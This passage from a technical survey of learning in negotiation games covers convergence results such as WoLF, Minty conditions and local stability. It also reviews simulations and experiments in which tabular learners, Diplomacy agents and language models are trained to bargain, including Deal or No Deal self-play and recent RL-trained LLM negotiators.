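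WoLF requires each player to know its own equilibrium policy, which can depend on the other side's payoffs, so it is not uncoupled. The convergence proof does not cover the practical version, which instead compares the player's current policy with its average past policy. In the demand game, WoLF could at most change which side gets 6, because the game has no stable equilibrium with an equal division.

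### Minty-type conditions

A game meets the Minty condition if there is some fixed set of policies x* that the players' combined gradient steps never point away from, wherever they start. In symbols, for every set of policies x,

Σ (x*ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∇ᵢVᵢ(x) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the players and ∇ᵢVᵢ is the direction that raises player i's payoff fastest. Zero-sum matrix games meet this condition, but some zero-sum stochastic games do not.

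*Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the condition in two ways. The terms of the sum can have positive weights that differ between players and states, and the inequality has to hold only on average over a sequence of policies.

The weights are enough to make the claim-checking game meet the relaxed condition. Let x be the amount by which the seller's probability of telling the truth exceeds its equilibrium level, and y the corresponding amount for the buyer's probability of believing. The seller's term in the sum is 5xy and the buyer's is −2xy, so the total is 3xy, which is negative whenever x and y have opposite signs. Multiplying the buyer's term by 2.5 makes the total zero, which meets the condition.

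When the total is zero, ordinary gradient steps move the players neither toward the equilibrium nor away from it, so they circle it. Anagnostides and colleagues use optimistic gradient steps, in which each player treats its last gradient as a forecast of the next one. The players then reach a pair of policies within ε of equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The players in the claim-checking game don't need to know the weight of 2.5, because it appears only in the proof.

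The demand game fails even the averaged version of the condition. If the players alternate between the two unequal deals, they earn 10 together each round. The condition then requires a fixed policy for each player that, when tested against the other side's recorded play, would bring their combined average to at least 10. No fixed policy averages more than 4 against that record, so the combined average is at most 8.

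For stochastic games, Anagnostides and colleagues also require that one player alone controls which state comes next. That rules out alternating offers, where either side can end the talks by accepting. The payoff condition holds in two-player zero-sum games and in some networks where players interact in pairs and all their payoffs add up to zero. Traders who only pass a fixed sum of money around might fit, but people usually trade because both sides gain, so their payoffs don't add up to zero.

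### Convergence near an equilibrium

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) classifies equilibria instead of games. It calls an equilibrium stable if the combined gradient points toward it from all nearby policies. Learners who start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with any desired probability below 1, provided their steps are small enough.

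Convergence speed depends on how strongly the gradients point toward the equilibrium. At a second-order stationary equilibrium, this pull grows at least in proportion to the distance. Players who see the state and their own rewards can then shrink their squared distance from equilibrium like 1/√n after n episodes, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes. At a strict equilibrium, the pull does not fade as the players get closer. If each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps and converts it into probabilities only when it needs a policy, the total eventually moves so far in one direction that noise no longer changes the policy, and the players reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes.

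Both unequal deals in the demand game are strict equilibria, so learners that start near one converge to it. Learners that start near the bad deal, in which each party claims the issue it cares about less, also converge to it. The randomised equilibria of the demand game and the claim-checking game are not stable in this sense, so the theorem does not cover bluffing.

The guarantee can't extend to all starting points in all games. Giannou and colleagues point out that gradient learners may start near a different equilibrium or a cycle, and that unlucky noise can push them away even from a good start. The theorem also assumes that every player observes the same state and that play can reach every state whatever the policies. Negotiations that end early can violate the second assumption, as they did with the zero-sum proofs. A designer could address this by starting practice negotiations in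 random rounds, but private information violates the first assumption, and removing it would change the problem.

### What real negotiations add

Adding realistic features to the demand game removes different conditions:

| Feature | What fails | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | The players no longer observe the same state | Convergence in special cases |
| Bluffing and checking | Best replies cycle, so no potential exists | Optimistic gradients or WoLF in small games |
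| Several issues | Equilibria may waste much of the possible gain | The potential argument, if each side makes a single claim |
| Repeated dealings with memory | Today's action changes tomorrow's state | Local convergence to strict equilibria, if the players share the state |

Learners can sometimes settle even when values are private. Suppose B sometimes has a rival offer worth 5 if the talks fail, but A doesn't know when. When B has the offer, it always does better by demanding 6. If B has it more than a third of the time, a hard demand earns A less than 4 on average, even if B is soft whenever it lacks the offer. A should therefore always be soft, and B gets 6 with or without the offer. The game now has only one equilibrium, which is easier to learn than the original two.

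But B then gains by making A overestimate how often the rival offer exists. If B can invent offers and A can pay to check them, the game resembles the claim-checking game, where each improvement by one side gives the other a reason to change. A game with that cycle can't have a potential, because the potential would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value.

Negotiating agents can therefore fail in three ways. They may never settle, like gradient learners in the claim-checking game. They may settle on a poor or lopsided deal, such as 0.2 each when 0.8 was available, or a 9–1 split. Or they may settle on a convention that only their training partner shares.

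A shared convention can fail when agents meet unfamiliar partners. Suppose two companies each train a buyer and a seller together in the demand game. The first company's buyer learns to demand 6 and its seller 4, while the second company's agents learn the reverse. Each pair is in equilibrium and earns a total of 10. If the first company's buyer meets the second company's seller, both demand 6 and get nothing. If the second company's buyer meets the first company's seller, both demand 4 and leave 2 unclaimed.

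Checking whether either agent could gain by changing its policy alone would expose agents whose policies never settle. Agents stuck with a poor deal or a private convention would still pass if tested with the partner they trained with.

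## Simulations with small negotiation games

Researchers ran learning algorithms against each other in small negotiation games before most of these proofs existed. Each learner kept a table with one number per action, or one per state and action, so a computer could simulate many thousands of negotiations and record the outcomes. These experiments show how often learners settle and what deals they reach in particular games and settings.

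### Learning to make and refuse ultimatums

In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of 10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If only whole numbers from 1 to 9 are allowed, a responder who cares only about money should accept even a demand of 9, because 1 is better than 0. So 9 is the only demand in an equilibrium without empty threats. But any other demand can be part of a Nash equilibrium if the responder would refuse anything higher.

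People usually demand much less than 9. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that a simple learner does the same. It gives each action a number, called a propensity, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. After each game, it adds its payoff to the propensity of the action it used. Successful actions become more common, and learning slows as the totals grow. The rule is uncoupled because a player needs to know only its own payoffs.

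Suppose both players start with nine equal propensities that add up to 10, so each action has an 11% chance. A proposer who demands 5 and gets it adds 5 to that propensity, which raises the chance of demanding 5 again to 41%. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 gains only 1, which raises the chance of accepting 9 again to 19%. Proposers therefore learn to avoid high demands faster than responders learn to accept them. Once high demands are rare, responders have few chances to learn that refusing them earns less than accepting them.

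Roth and Erev tried several versions of the rule from random starting points. One version permanently drops any action whose probability falls below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, only 35 of 100 runs of this version had settled on a single demand, and only 3 of those on 9. Some runs stopped at a point that was not an equilibrium. In one, the proposer always demanded 6, although the responder would usually have accepted 8.

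Another version never drops an action. It gives 5% of each payoff to neighbouring actions and shrinks every propensity by 0.1% per round, so older payoffs count for less. After 100,000 rounds, 8 was the most common demand in 80 of 100 runs. In all five runs that continued to a million rounds, the most common demand was 9.

The versions behaved similarly for about the first 10,000 rounds, so a theorem about the long run would distinguish rules that nobody could tell apart in practice. Roth and Erev argued that the "intermediate term", when learning has slowed but not stopped, matters more for real behavior. None of the yearly labor markets Roth had studied went more than fifty years, or fifty rounds, without changing enough to become a different game.

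They also started the model from the choices people in four countries made in the first two rounds of an experiment. The most common opening demand was half the money in every country. By the tenth round it had risen to 60% in Israel but was still half in the United States and Slovenia. In the simulations, the most common Israeli demand typically rose from half to 60% after about four rounds, while the Slovenian one was still half after 1,000. Since the human data cover only ten rounds, this comparison tests the early direction of learning, not its end point.

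### A proof for the ultimatum game

Thirty years later, Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, proved that a different learning algorithm always converges in the ultimatum game. Because the game is weakly acyclic, other researchers had already found algorithms that converge in it, but those were not no-regret. Kamp and colleagues used a standard no-regret algorithm, "follow the regularised leader", in which each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximises what it would have earned so far minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. From any starting point, the players' current strategies get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium and stay there.

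The proof tracks the highest offer that the responder still sometimes insists on. Suppose this is 5 out of 10. A proposer who offers 5 keeps 5 for certain. One who offers 4 keeps 6, unless the responder is insisting on 5 that time. Offering 5 is better only if the responder insists on it more than one time in six. Each lower offer makes insisting on 5 look worse to the responder, who becomes less likely to do it. Either the proposer settles on 5 before that probability drops below one in six, or the responder eventually gives up on 5 and the process repeats at a lower number. The highest number never rises, so the process must end.

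The theorem doesn't determine which division the players will reach. It also requires each player to learn what every possible action would have earned, whereas Roth and Erev's players learn only from the action they took. The bound on the time needed becomes exponential after the first contest and grows even faster with later ones. But in simulations, the learners converged under every condition that Kamp and colleagues tried, often to unequal divisions. They also converged in a version where the responder can make one counter-offer, although no one has yet proved convergence for that version. Some of the strategies learned in it included threats that the player would not have wanted to carry out.

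### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners against a fixed opponent and a learning one. All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against the fixed opponent, Tit for Tat. This was expected, because a learner that includes the last round in its state faces an ordinary Markov decision process against Tit for Tat. Under a common choice of payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always cooperating with Tit for Tat is worth 30, and always defecting is worth 14.

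The same learners had difficulty when the opponent was another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this partly to the changing environment and partly to the opponent having no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents did best with longer histories, longer periods of exploration, and lookup tables instead of recurrent neural networks. But longer histories give an agent more states to learn about, because a record of the last k rounds has 4^k possible values, which is 4 for one round and 1,024 for five.

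Randomness in learning may also help. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023) studies two learners that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally pick at random. The fluctuations that learning itself produces make cooperation more likely. A model that tracked only the learners' average behavior would not show this effect.

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich designed a Q-learner called M-Qubed for repeated general-sum games against other learners. Its state consists of the players' recent joint actions. It balances playing the best response to its current estimates with limiting losses and taking risks that might pay off. In simulations, it learned to make profitable compromises with many kinds of partner in a wide range of games. Taking turns to demand 6 in the demand game would be such a compromise. Deliberately taking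 turns requires remembering who got 6 last time, which a learner with only one state can't do.

### Training both negotiators at once

*Reinforcement learning in extensive form games with incomplete information* (Lazaric, Munoz de Cote and Gatti, 2007) moves from one-shot choices to alternating offers with a deadline. It proposes a learning principle intended to prevent the oscillations that arise when both sides learn. In the experiments, self-interested learners converged faster with this principle, but that result does not guarantee convergence.

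Dialogue researchers usually trained a system, such as one for booking flights, against a program that imitated a user. In a negotiation, that program has to negotiate too, so building it is as hard as building the system itself. Training two learners against each other avoids having to build one.

Michael English and Peter Heeman were the first in the field to try this, in 2005, with two agents that had to agree on how to furnish a room. According to *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies* (Georgila, Nelson and Traum, 2014), each agent used an ordinary single-agent method and had only 32 states and 5 actions. The state recorded whether an offer was pending but not what the offer was. English and Heeman still reported convergence problems, despite the small number of states and actions.

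### Apples and oranges

Georgila and colleagues tested whether algorithms designed for changing opponents would do better. In their game, two agents divide equal numbers of apples and oranges. Agent A gets 300 points per apple and 200 per orange, and agent B gets the reverse. With four of each fruit, the best joint deal gives A all the apples and B all the oranges, for 1,200 points each. Splitting both fruits evenly gives them 1,000 each.

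The agents take turns accepting the current offer or making a new one, and neither knows what the fruit is worth to the other. Each move carries a 10-point penalty, and the negotiation fails if they have not agreed after 20 offers each. An agent's state consists of the current offer, how often the other side has rejected it (up to four times), and whether either agent has accepted it. The state excludes the round number, so the agents cannot learn to concede more as the deadline approaches. With five of each fruit, there are 36 possible offers, and each agent has to learn 13,320 Q-values.

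Policy hill-climbing learns the same Q-values as Q-learning, but keeps a randomised policy and gradually shifts it toward the action with the highest current Q-value. Georgila and colleagues tried it with a small step (0.05), with a large step (0.2), and in Bowling and Veloso's WoLF version, which switches between the two.

Training lasted five epochs, each with 25,000 to 400,000 negotiations. The agents then stopped learning and negotiated with each other for one more epoch. The score is the average distance between each agent's reward and its reward in the best joint deal, before the cost of moves. Since one agent must make the offer and the other must accept it, the ideal score is 10. The table shows averages over 20 runs with 100,000 negotiations per epoch.

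| Apples and oranges (of each) | Q-values per agent | Q-learning | Hill-climbing, small steps | Hill-climbing, large steps | WoLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,720 | 11.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6,500 | 15 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13,320 | 45.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 24,500 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| 7 | 41,600 | 95 | 187.8 | 56 | 88.6 |

Georgila and colleagues concluded that Q-learning failed to converge except in very small problems, while hill-climbing always converged given enough training. Even with longer epochs, Q-learning remained the worst of the four algorithms. This makes sense because a small change in a Q-learner's estimates can make it switch to a completely different offer, which abruptly changes the other agent's environment, while a policy that changes gradually gives the other agent time to adjust.

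"Failed" is a strong word for Q-learning's result with five of each fruit, however. Its average shortfall from the ideal was about 35 points out of 1,500, or 2.4%. If a run ended with A getting one orange as well as all the apples, A would gain 200 points and B would lose 300, for a score of 250. Three such runs out of 20, with the rest ideal, would average 46, close to Q-learning's 45.4. One such run would give an average of 22, close to WoLF's 22.9. The published averages are therefore compatible with most runs of both methods ending at the ideal deal, though they do not show whether this happened.

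The three hill-climbing methods did not differ significantly. This surprised Georgila and colleagues, because Bowling and Veloso had found WoLF did better than ordinary hill-climbing in other games. WoLF's changing step size helps when policies circle. Learners in this game may not circle much, since both sides gain a lot from any reasonable agreement.

### Why small steps did badly with seven of each fruit

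With seven of each fruit, hill-climbing with small steps scored 187.8, about twice as far from the ideal as Q-learning. Georgila and colleagues explain that this problem needs more than 400,000 negotiations per epoch, and that after 100,000 the policies were still partly random.

Learning takes so long because the update rule shifts probability between actions slowly. At each visit to a state, it lowers the probability of each action that doesn't look best by at most the step size divided by the number of other actions. With seven of each fruit there are 65 actions, so the most it can take from each is 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. An agent that has settled on one offer and then finds a better one needs 1,280 visits to that state to switch completely, or 320 with large steps, while a Q-learner switches at once. This limit on each update protects against sudden changes, but it slows learning more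 as the number of possible deals grows.

Even in the successful runs, the hill-climbing methods needed about 125,000 negotiations per epoch with four of each fruit, 225,000 with five and 350,000 with six. With five, the total was more than a million negotiations, even though the fruit and the preferences never changed and there were only 36 possible divisions.

### Why exploration had to start high

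In these experiments, the agents chose at random 95% of the time in the first epoch, then 80%, 50%, 30% and finally 10%. When Georgila and colleagues kept the rate of random choices at 30% throughout, the agents had not converged after 225,000 negotiations per epoch with four of each fruit, or after 400,000 with five. They attributed the need for so much exploration to both agents learning at once.

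An opponent that moves at random 95% of the time behaves almost the same whatever it has learned, so at first each agent has a nearly fixed environment in which to estimate its Q-values. As exploration falls, the opponent gradually follows its learned policy more often. If exploration instead stays at 30% throughout, most of the opponent's moves depend from the start on estimates that are still poor and changing. Random moves also uncover deals that neither agent would otherwise try. With five of each fruit and both agents choosing completely at random, the chance that the first makes the ideal offer and the second accepts it is only 1 in 1,369.

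The comparison doesn't show that exploration had to decline. The falling schedule averages 53% exploration, against 30% for the constant one, so it may have worked partly because the agents explored more overall. A run at a constant 53% would have separated the effect of the decline from the effect of more exploration.

### The best joint deal is not a test of equilibrium

A pair of agents could score a perfect 10 without being in equilibrium. Suppose there are five of each fruit, and B would accept any offer with at least one orange, but A always offers all five oranges. They reach the best joint deal and get 1,500 each, less the cost of their moves. But A could offer one orange, keep the rest of the fruit, and get 2,300.

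Agents in equilibrium could also score badly. If A refuses anything less than five apples and an orange, and B refuses anything less than four oranges, then A gets 1,700 and B gets 1,200. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, yet the score is 250. The measure rewards a large total and an equal division, which are reasonable goals for a designer, but it does not measure whether either agent could exploit the other.

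A researcher could test for equilibrium by freezing one agent's final policy and training the other agent against it to see whether the other agent's reward rises. Georgila and colleagues tested the trained agents only against each other. They also stopped all learning before the test, so the scores do not show whether the policies would have stayed the same had both agents kept learning, as rival companies' agents might.

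### What a set of runs can establish

If all 20 runs of an experiment succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If all 100 runs succeed, it could be as high as 3%. These limits apply only to the game, settings and random starting points used in the experiment, whereas a convergence theorem also covers rare games that no one would think to simulate.

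A short run can also make a slow learner look as if it has settled or as if it performs poorly. Roth and Erev's players seemed to have almost stopped at moderate demands, but hundreds of thousands of rounds later, one version was still moving toward a demand of 9. Hill-climbing with small steps looked worse than Q-learning at 100,000 negotiations per epoch because it had not finished learning.

Simulations are more useful for questions that the theorems don't answer. Kamp and colleagues' theorem shows that learners reach some equilibrium of the ultimatum game, but only their simulations show how often the division is unequal. Simulations also show what usually happens within a practical amount of training, while the worst-case bounds do not.

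### Changing partners

Learning to negotiate can be hard even without a learning opponent. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Party Trading Dialog*, Hiraoka, Georgila and colleagues (2015) had a single learner trade with one, two or three simulated traders rather than another learner. They found that learning an effective policy was very hard even in simple trading tasks. Their best method, which used a neural network and rewarded the learner along the way, did at least as well as two strong hand-written policies.

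*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methodologies in Two-Party and Three-Party Negotiation Dialogue* (Xiao and Georgila, 2018) compared agents that learned from a hand-written simulated user with agents that learned together. The agents had to choose a table, a chair and a couch that would earn the group the most points. Each agent at first knew only its own preferences, which changed at random from one dialogue to the next. The results table shows how often pairs found the best solution in 10,000 test dialogues in which misunderstandings occurred 30% of the time.

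| Pair | Best solution |
|---|---|
| Two agents that each learned from a simulated user | 85.6% |
| Two agents from co-learning | 82.0% |
| One agent of each kind | 83.6% |
| Two simulated users | 84.8% |

In nearly all the other dialogues, the agents agreed on a worse solution. With three negotiators, the success rate fell to between 67% and 70%, whether they had learned together, from simulated users, or from a mixture of both.

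The mixed pairs matter most because they would expose private conventions between training partners. Agents in these pairs did hardly any worse. But the task left little room for such conventions, since everyone was trying to raise the same total. The agents also learned only what type of move to make, such as proposing or accepting, while hand-written rules chose the furniture. Two rivals who had each learned to demand the larger share would not have that help.

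Xiao and Georgila also replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network and got similar results. In this task, the hand-written rules had reduced the negotiation to a few yes-or-no facts and a handful of moves, so a table was enough.

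## Experiments with neural networks and language models

Negotiators who write in ordinary sentences have too many possible moves to list in a table. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^60 different strings of 20 words. A neural network instead calculates the probability of each next word from adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model is a very large network of this kind that developers first train on a huge amount of text. Because the network uses the same weights in every situation, an update after one conversation also changes the agent's behavior in others. The convergence proofs for tables assume that each entry changes separately, so they don't cover these agents even when the opponent is fixed.

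### Deal or No Deal

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known test in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 for the whole collection. The players exchange messages, then separately report what they agreed. Both get 0 if their reports conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

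In one game, a program and a human partner divided a book, a hat and three balls. The program valued the book at 6 points, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The program got the book and the hat for 10 points, and the person got the balls for 6. If the person had also got the hat, the scores would have been 6 and 7, a smaller total but a more equal division.

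Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its score in practice games against a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the agents' language drifted from human language, so they froze one copy and trained only the other. They also added an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates.

The drift isn't surprising, because the reward depends only on the final division. Two agents can change the meaning of a phrase together without losing any reward, even if no person could understand them. Freezing one copy keeps the language stable, but it also turns the problem back into one with a single learner.

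Training against the frozen partner prepared the agent poorly for negotiating with people. The table gives the trained agent's average score, counting failed negotiations as 0. The last version also plans ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation for each of ten candidate messages.

| Version | Score against the frozen model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
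| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agents' scores by 1.7 points against the frozen model but lowered them by 0.4 against people. The trained agents often repeated the same demand in different words. The frozen model tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

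### Changing how opposed the interests are

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) makes the same game more or less competitive by changing only the rewards. Each player receives its own score plus λ times the other player's score. At λ = 1, both players receive the total, so their interests are identical. The original game, which the paper calls semi-competitive, has λ = 0. At λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

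Liao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model the public could fine-tune (train further). They had two copies play 500 games, kept the dialogues in which a player's reward was above average, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this process up to ten times. Both copies therefore stayed fixed during each batch of games and changed together afterwards.

| Version | Score in self-play, before and after | Score with people, before and after | Agreement with people, before and after |
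|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | 0.4, 5.8 | 0.8, 4.9 | 13.3%, 76.5% |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7, 12.1 | 4.6, 11.6 | 32.7%, 64.0% |

Cooperative scores are higher partly because they include both players' points. The highest possible average score in self-play is 15 in the cooperative version and 7.5 in the semi-competitive one.

Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. Before training, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement only 6.8% of the time, often because they invented items or contradicted what they had just agreed. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between the amount of training and the score was 0.29. When Liao and colleagues left out the games that ended without a deal, the correlation fell to −0.04, which means the model had learned to reach deals with people but not to get better ones. Newer models have less to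 gain in this way, since the five that Bergemann and colleagues tested reached a deal in 86% to 98% of the negotiations where one was possible, without special training.

Self-play scores can also miss a decline in performance with people. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played, then added three rounds of self-play. The semi-competitive score in self-play stayed between 5.5 and 5.8 throughout. The score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds and then dropped to 3.6 in the third, though some of that drop may be noise.

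### Why the zero-sum version failed

In the zero-sum version, self-play led the copies to agree with each other more often, but the model's results in 100 games against GPT-4 after each round did not really improve, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal. The model had learned to submit its claims backwards, listing the items that its opponent was supposed to receive. The claims still match when two copies both do this, but not when a copy plays a person.

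Self-play succeeded in games that have no general guarantee and failed in zero-sum games, which have several. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the zero-sum guarantees cover only particular algorithms that keep exploring and update their estimates in specific ways, and imitating the games that went well does not meet those conditions. Few zero-sum games ended in a deal, so the model had few rewarded examples to copy, and Liao and colleagues think this allowed the backwards claims to spread.

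The theorems also don't guarantee that zero-sum players will reach a deal. A player who always claims every item gets a reward of 10 if the other side claims nothing, and otherwise there is no deal and the reward is 0. Either player can therefore guarantee at least 0, so the value of the game is 0. Two players who both claim everything are in equilibrium, so a perfectly trained zero-sum player might never make a deal.

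The model's backwards claims are evidence of bad play, but its failure to agree with people is not. An opponent who noticed the habit could agree to take the worthless items and then claim the valuable ones. The model would claim the worthless items for itself, so the deal would go through and the model would receive a negative reward.

The semi-competitive result doesn't conflict with the theorems either, because an algorithm without a general guarantee can still improve in a particular game. An average score of 5.8 also doesn't show whether either player could have gained by changing its policy.

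### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which players compete for territory in Europe by writing orders for their units and revealing them simultaneously. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the version without messages, using self-play and no human games.

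DORA descends from Nash-Q. On each turn, it generates a limited list of candidate actions for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as training targets for its value network. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version that uses a table instead of networks converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then froze DORA and trained a second agent only to beat it, which won 90.5% of its games. An equilibrium player that took both sides equally often would average at least 50% against any opponent, so DORA was still far from equilibrium even though it outperformed top human players.

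The full game has seven players. It is still zero-sum, because the players share a fixed total, but the minimax theorem applies only to two-player games. With more players, two can gain together at the expense of a third, and policies from different equilibria may be incompatible. In the next table, one agent plays against six copies of another, so an agent equal in strength to its opponents would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games.

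| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run plays alone |

The last row is the most informative because the two runs used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs converged to different equilibria. An attack in Diplomacy often needs one player to move a unit and another to support exactly that move. Allies that have learned to attack through different regions therefore fail to coordinate, much as two companies' agents did in the demand game when each pair had learned its own rule about who demands 6.

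The starting point affects which convention the agents learn. A related agent that began from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built on this by training an agent in self-play while also modelling how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the agent ranked first and third by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Following human conventions worked better in the seven-player game than discovering new ones.

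### Language models trained against a fixed opponent

Most recent work on bargaining keeps the opponent fixed during training. Bergemann and colleagues do this to keep the rewards stationary and to prevent two learners from drifting together into a degenerate equilibrium. They train the model with GRPO, which has it negotiate the same case several times and makes the messages from the better attempts more likely.

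Versions of the open model Qwen3 learned to negotiate in two stages. They first imitated negotiations between copies of a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of the available gain that the smaller model (8 billion weights) captured as a buyer.

| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
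| GPT-4.1 (used in training) | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| o3-mini (not used in training) | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

Reinforcement learning undid nearly all the gain from imitation, though it restored the deal rate, which imitation had lowered. The reward explains both effects. Its payoff term was 0 both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so it did not penalize a loss-making deal more than walking away, and the model learned to close deals. When no price could benefit both sides, the smaller model as seller made a deal in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1, up from 0.5% after imitation. Training against a fixed opponent avoids the moving-target problem, but it can't correct a badly chosen reward.

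In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalised a buyer for offering more than its budget. The buyer's reward for a deal was the amount it saved against its budget, divided by the gap between that budget and the seller's cost. If the budget was 50 and the cost was 30, a price of 35 earned 0.75. Walking away earned 0, and an offer above the budget earned −1. The seller was a frozen language model, and a program blocked any offer from it below cost, so the buyer couldn't confuse it into selling at a loss.

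Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget. During the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower. It then began opening too low, and between rounds 12 and 20 the talks often ended in deadlock. Later it learned to back up low offers with persuasion and to concede when necessary. The final model, with 30 billion weights, captured more of the gain than models over ten times its size and also did well against stronger sellers absent from its training.

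This seller never learned, and the temporary collapse in deals came from the buyer's search for a better policy. Such a collapse is therefore not proof that two learners are destabilising each other.

This kind of training often produces tougher bargaining. In a haggling task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the untrained buyer almost always opened at or above its own target price. Training changed both its opening offers and its willingness to hold to them, and reinforcement learning raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" to 13.3%. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that learns from its profit alone and is meant to probe several buyers for the one with the largest budget. These tactics work when the other side gives way. If both sides have learned to make final offers, they are in the same position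 as two hard players in the demand game.

A policy can also depend on the model it practised against. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two frozen GPT models and tested them against two new buyers, one from the GPT family and one from the Claude family. Each negotiation scored between 0 and 1 if it ended in a deal and −0.3 if it did not. One small seller, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, improved by 0.05 on average. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against the Claude buyer, while the gap for other sellers of that size was between 0.032 and 0.079. Its writing also deteriorated, and 92% of its messages contained fragments of computer code.

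Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once and tested one buyer from each family, so they can't tell whether the family caused the gap. Other sellers did transfer well. At three times the standard learning rate, the score of a seller with 12 billion weights rose from 0.525 to 0.601, above the 0.515 and 0.504 that two leading models scored in the same role.

### Training both sides with IB-RL

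In *IB-RL* (isolated bilateral reinforcement learning), Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained both negotiators. The two agents share dialogues but have separate weights and rewards, and each learns only from its own messages. The algorithm rates how well a dialogue went for an agent by comparing that agent's reward only with its rewards in other dialogues about the same case. Unlike a LOLA player, neither agent predicts how the other will learn.

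Two further measures are meant to keep the learning stable:

- Each agent keeps a pool of its past versions. In 70% of training rounds, the two current agents play each other. In the rest, one of them faces an old version of the other.
- The agents update at different speeds. In a car-sales task, the customer updated half as often as the salesperson, with a learning rate one tenth as large.

Playing against past versions is loosely like fictitious play, in which a player responds to the whole record of an opponent's actions. The slower customer resembles the player that takes smaller steps in the method of Daskalakis and colleagues. Both ideas come from proofs for zero-sum games, but none of those proofs covers two language models with private information in a general-sum game, so the support for IB-RL is experimental.

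In Deal or No Deal, Wang and colleagues compared IB-RL with agents trained against a frozen opponent, either Qwen or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement for models with 9 billion weights. None of the agents had trained against GLM-5.2.

| Agent | With its training partner | With DeepSeek | With GLM-5.2 | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 89.7 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 56.3 |
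| Trained against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 46.2 |
| First co-learner | 97.4 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 71.9 |
| Second co-learner | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 70.6 |

The co-learners agreed more often than the other agents in every column. Wang and colleagues argue that training against a frozen opponent teaches an agent to exploit that opponent's habits, and they cite the low agreement with copies as evidence. This explanation fits the agent that trained against Qwen, which also did much worse with DeepSeek. It fits the other agent less well, because that agent had trouble only with copies of itself and did slightly better with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2 than with its training partner.

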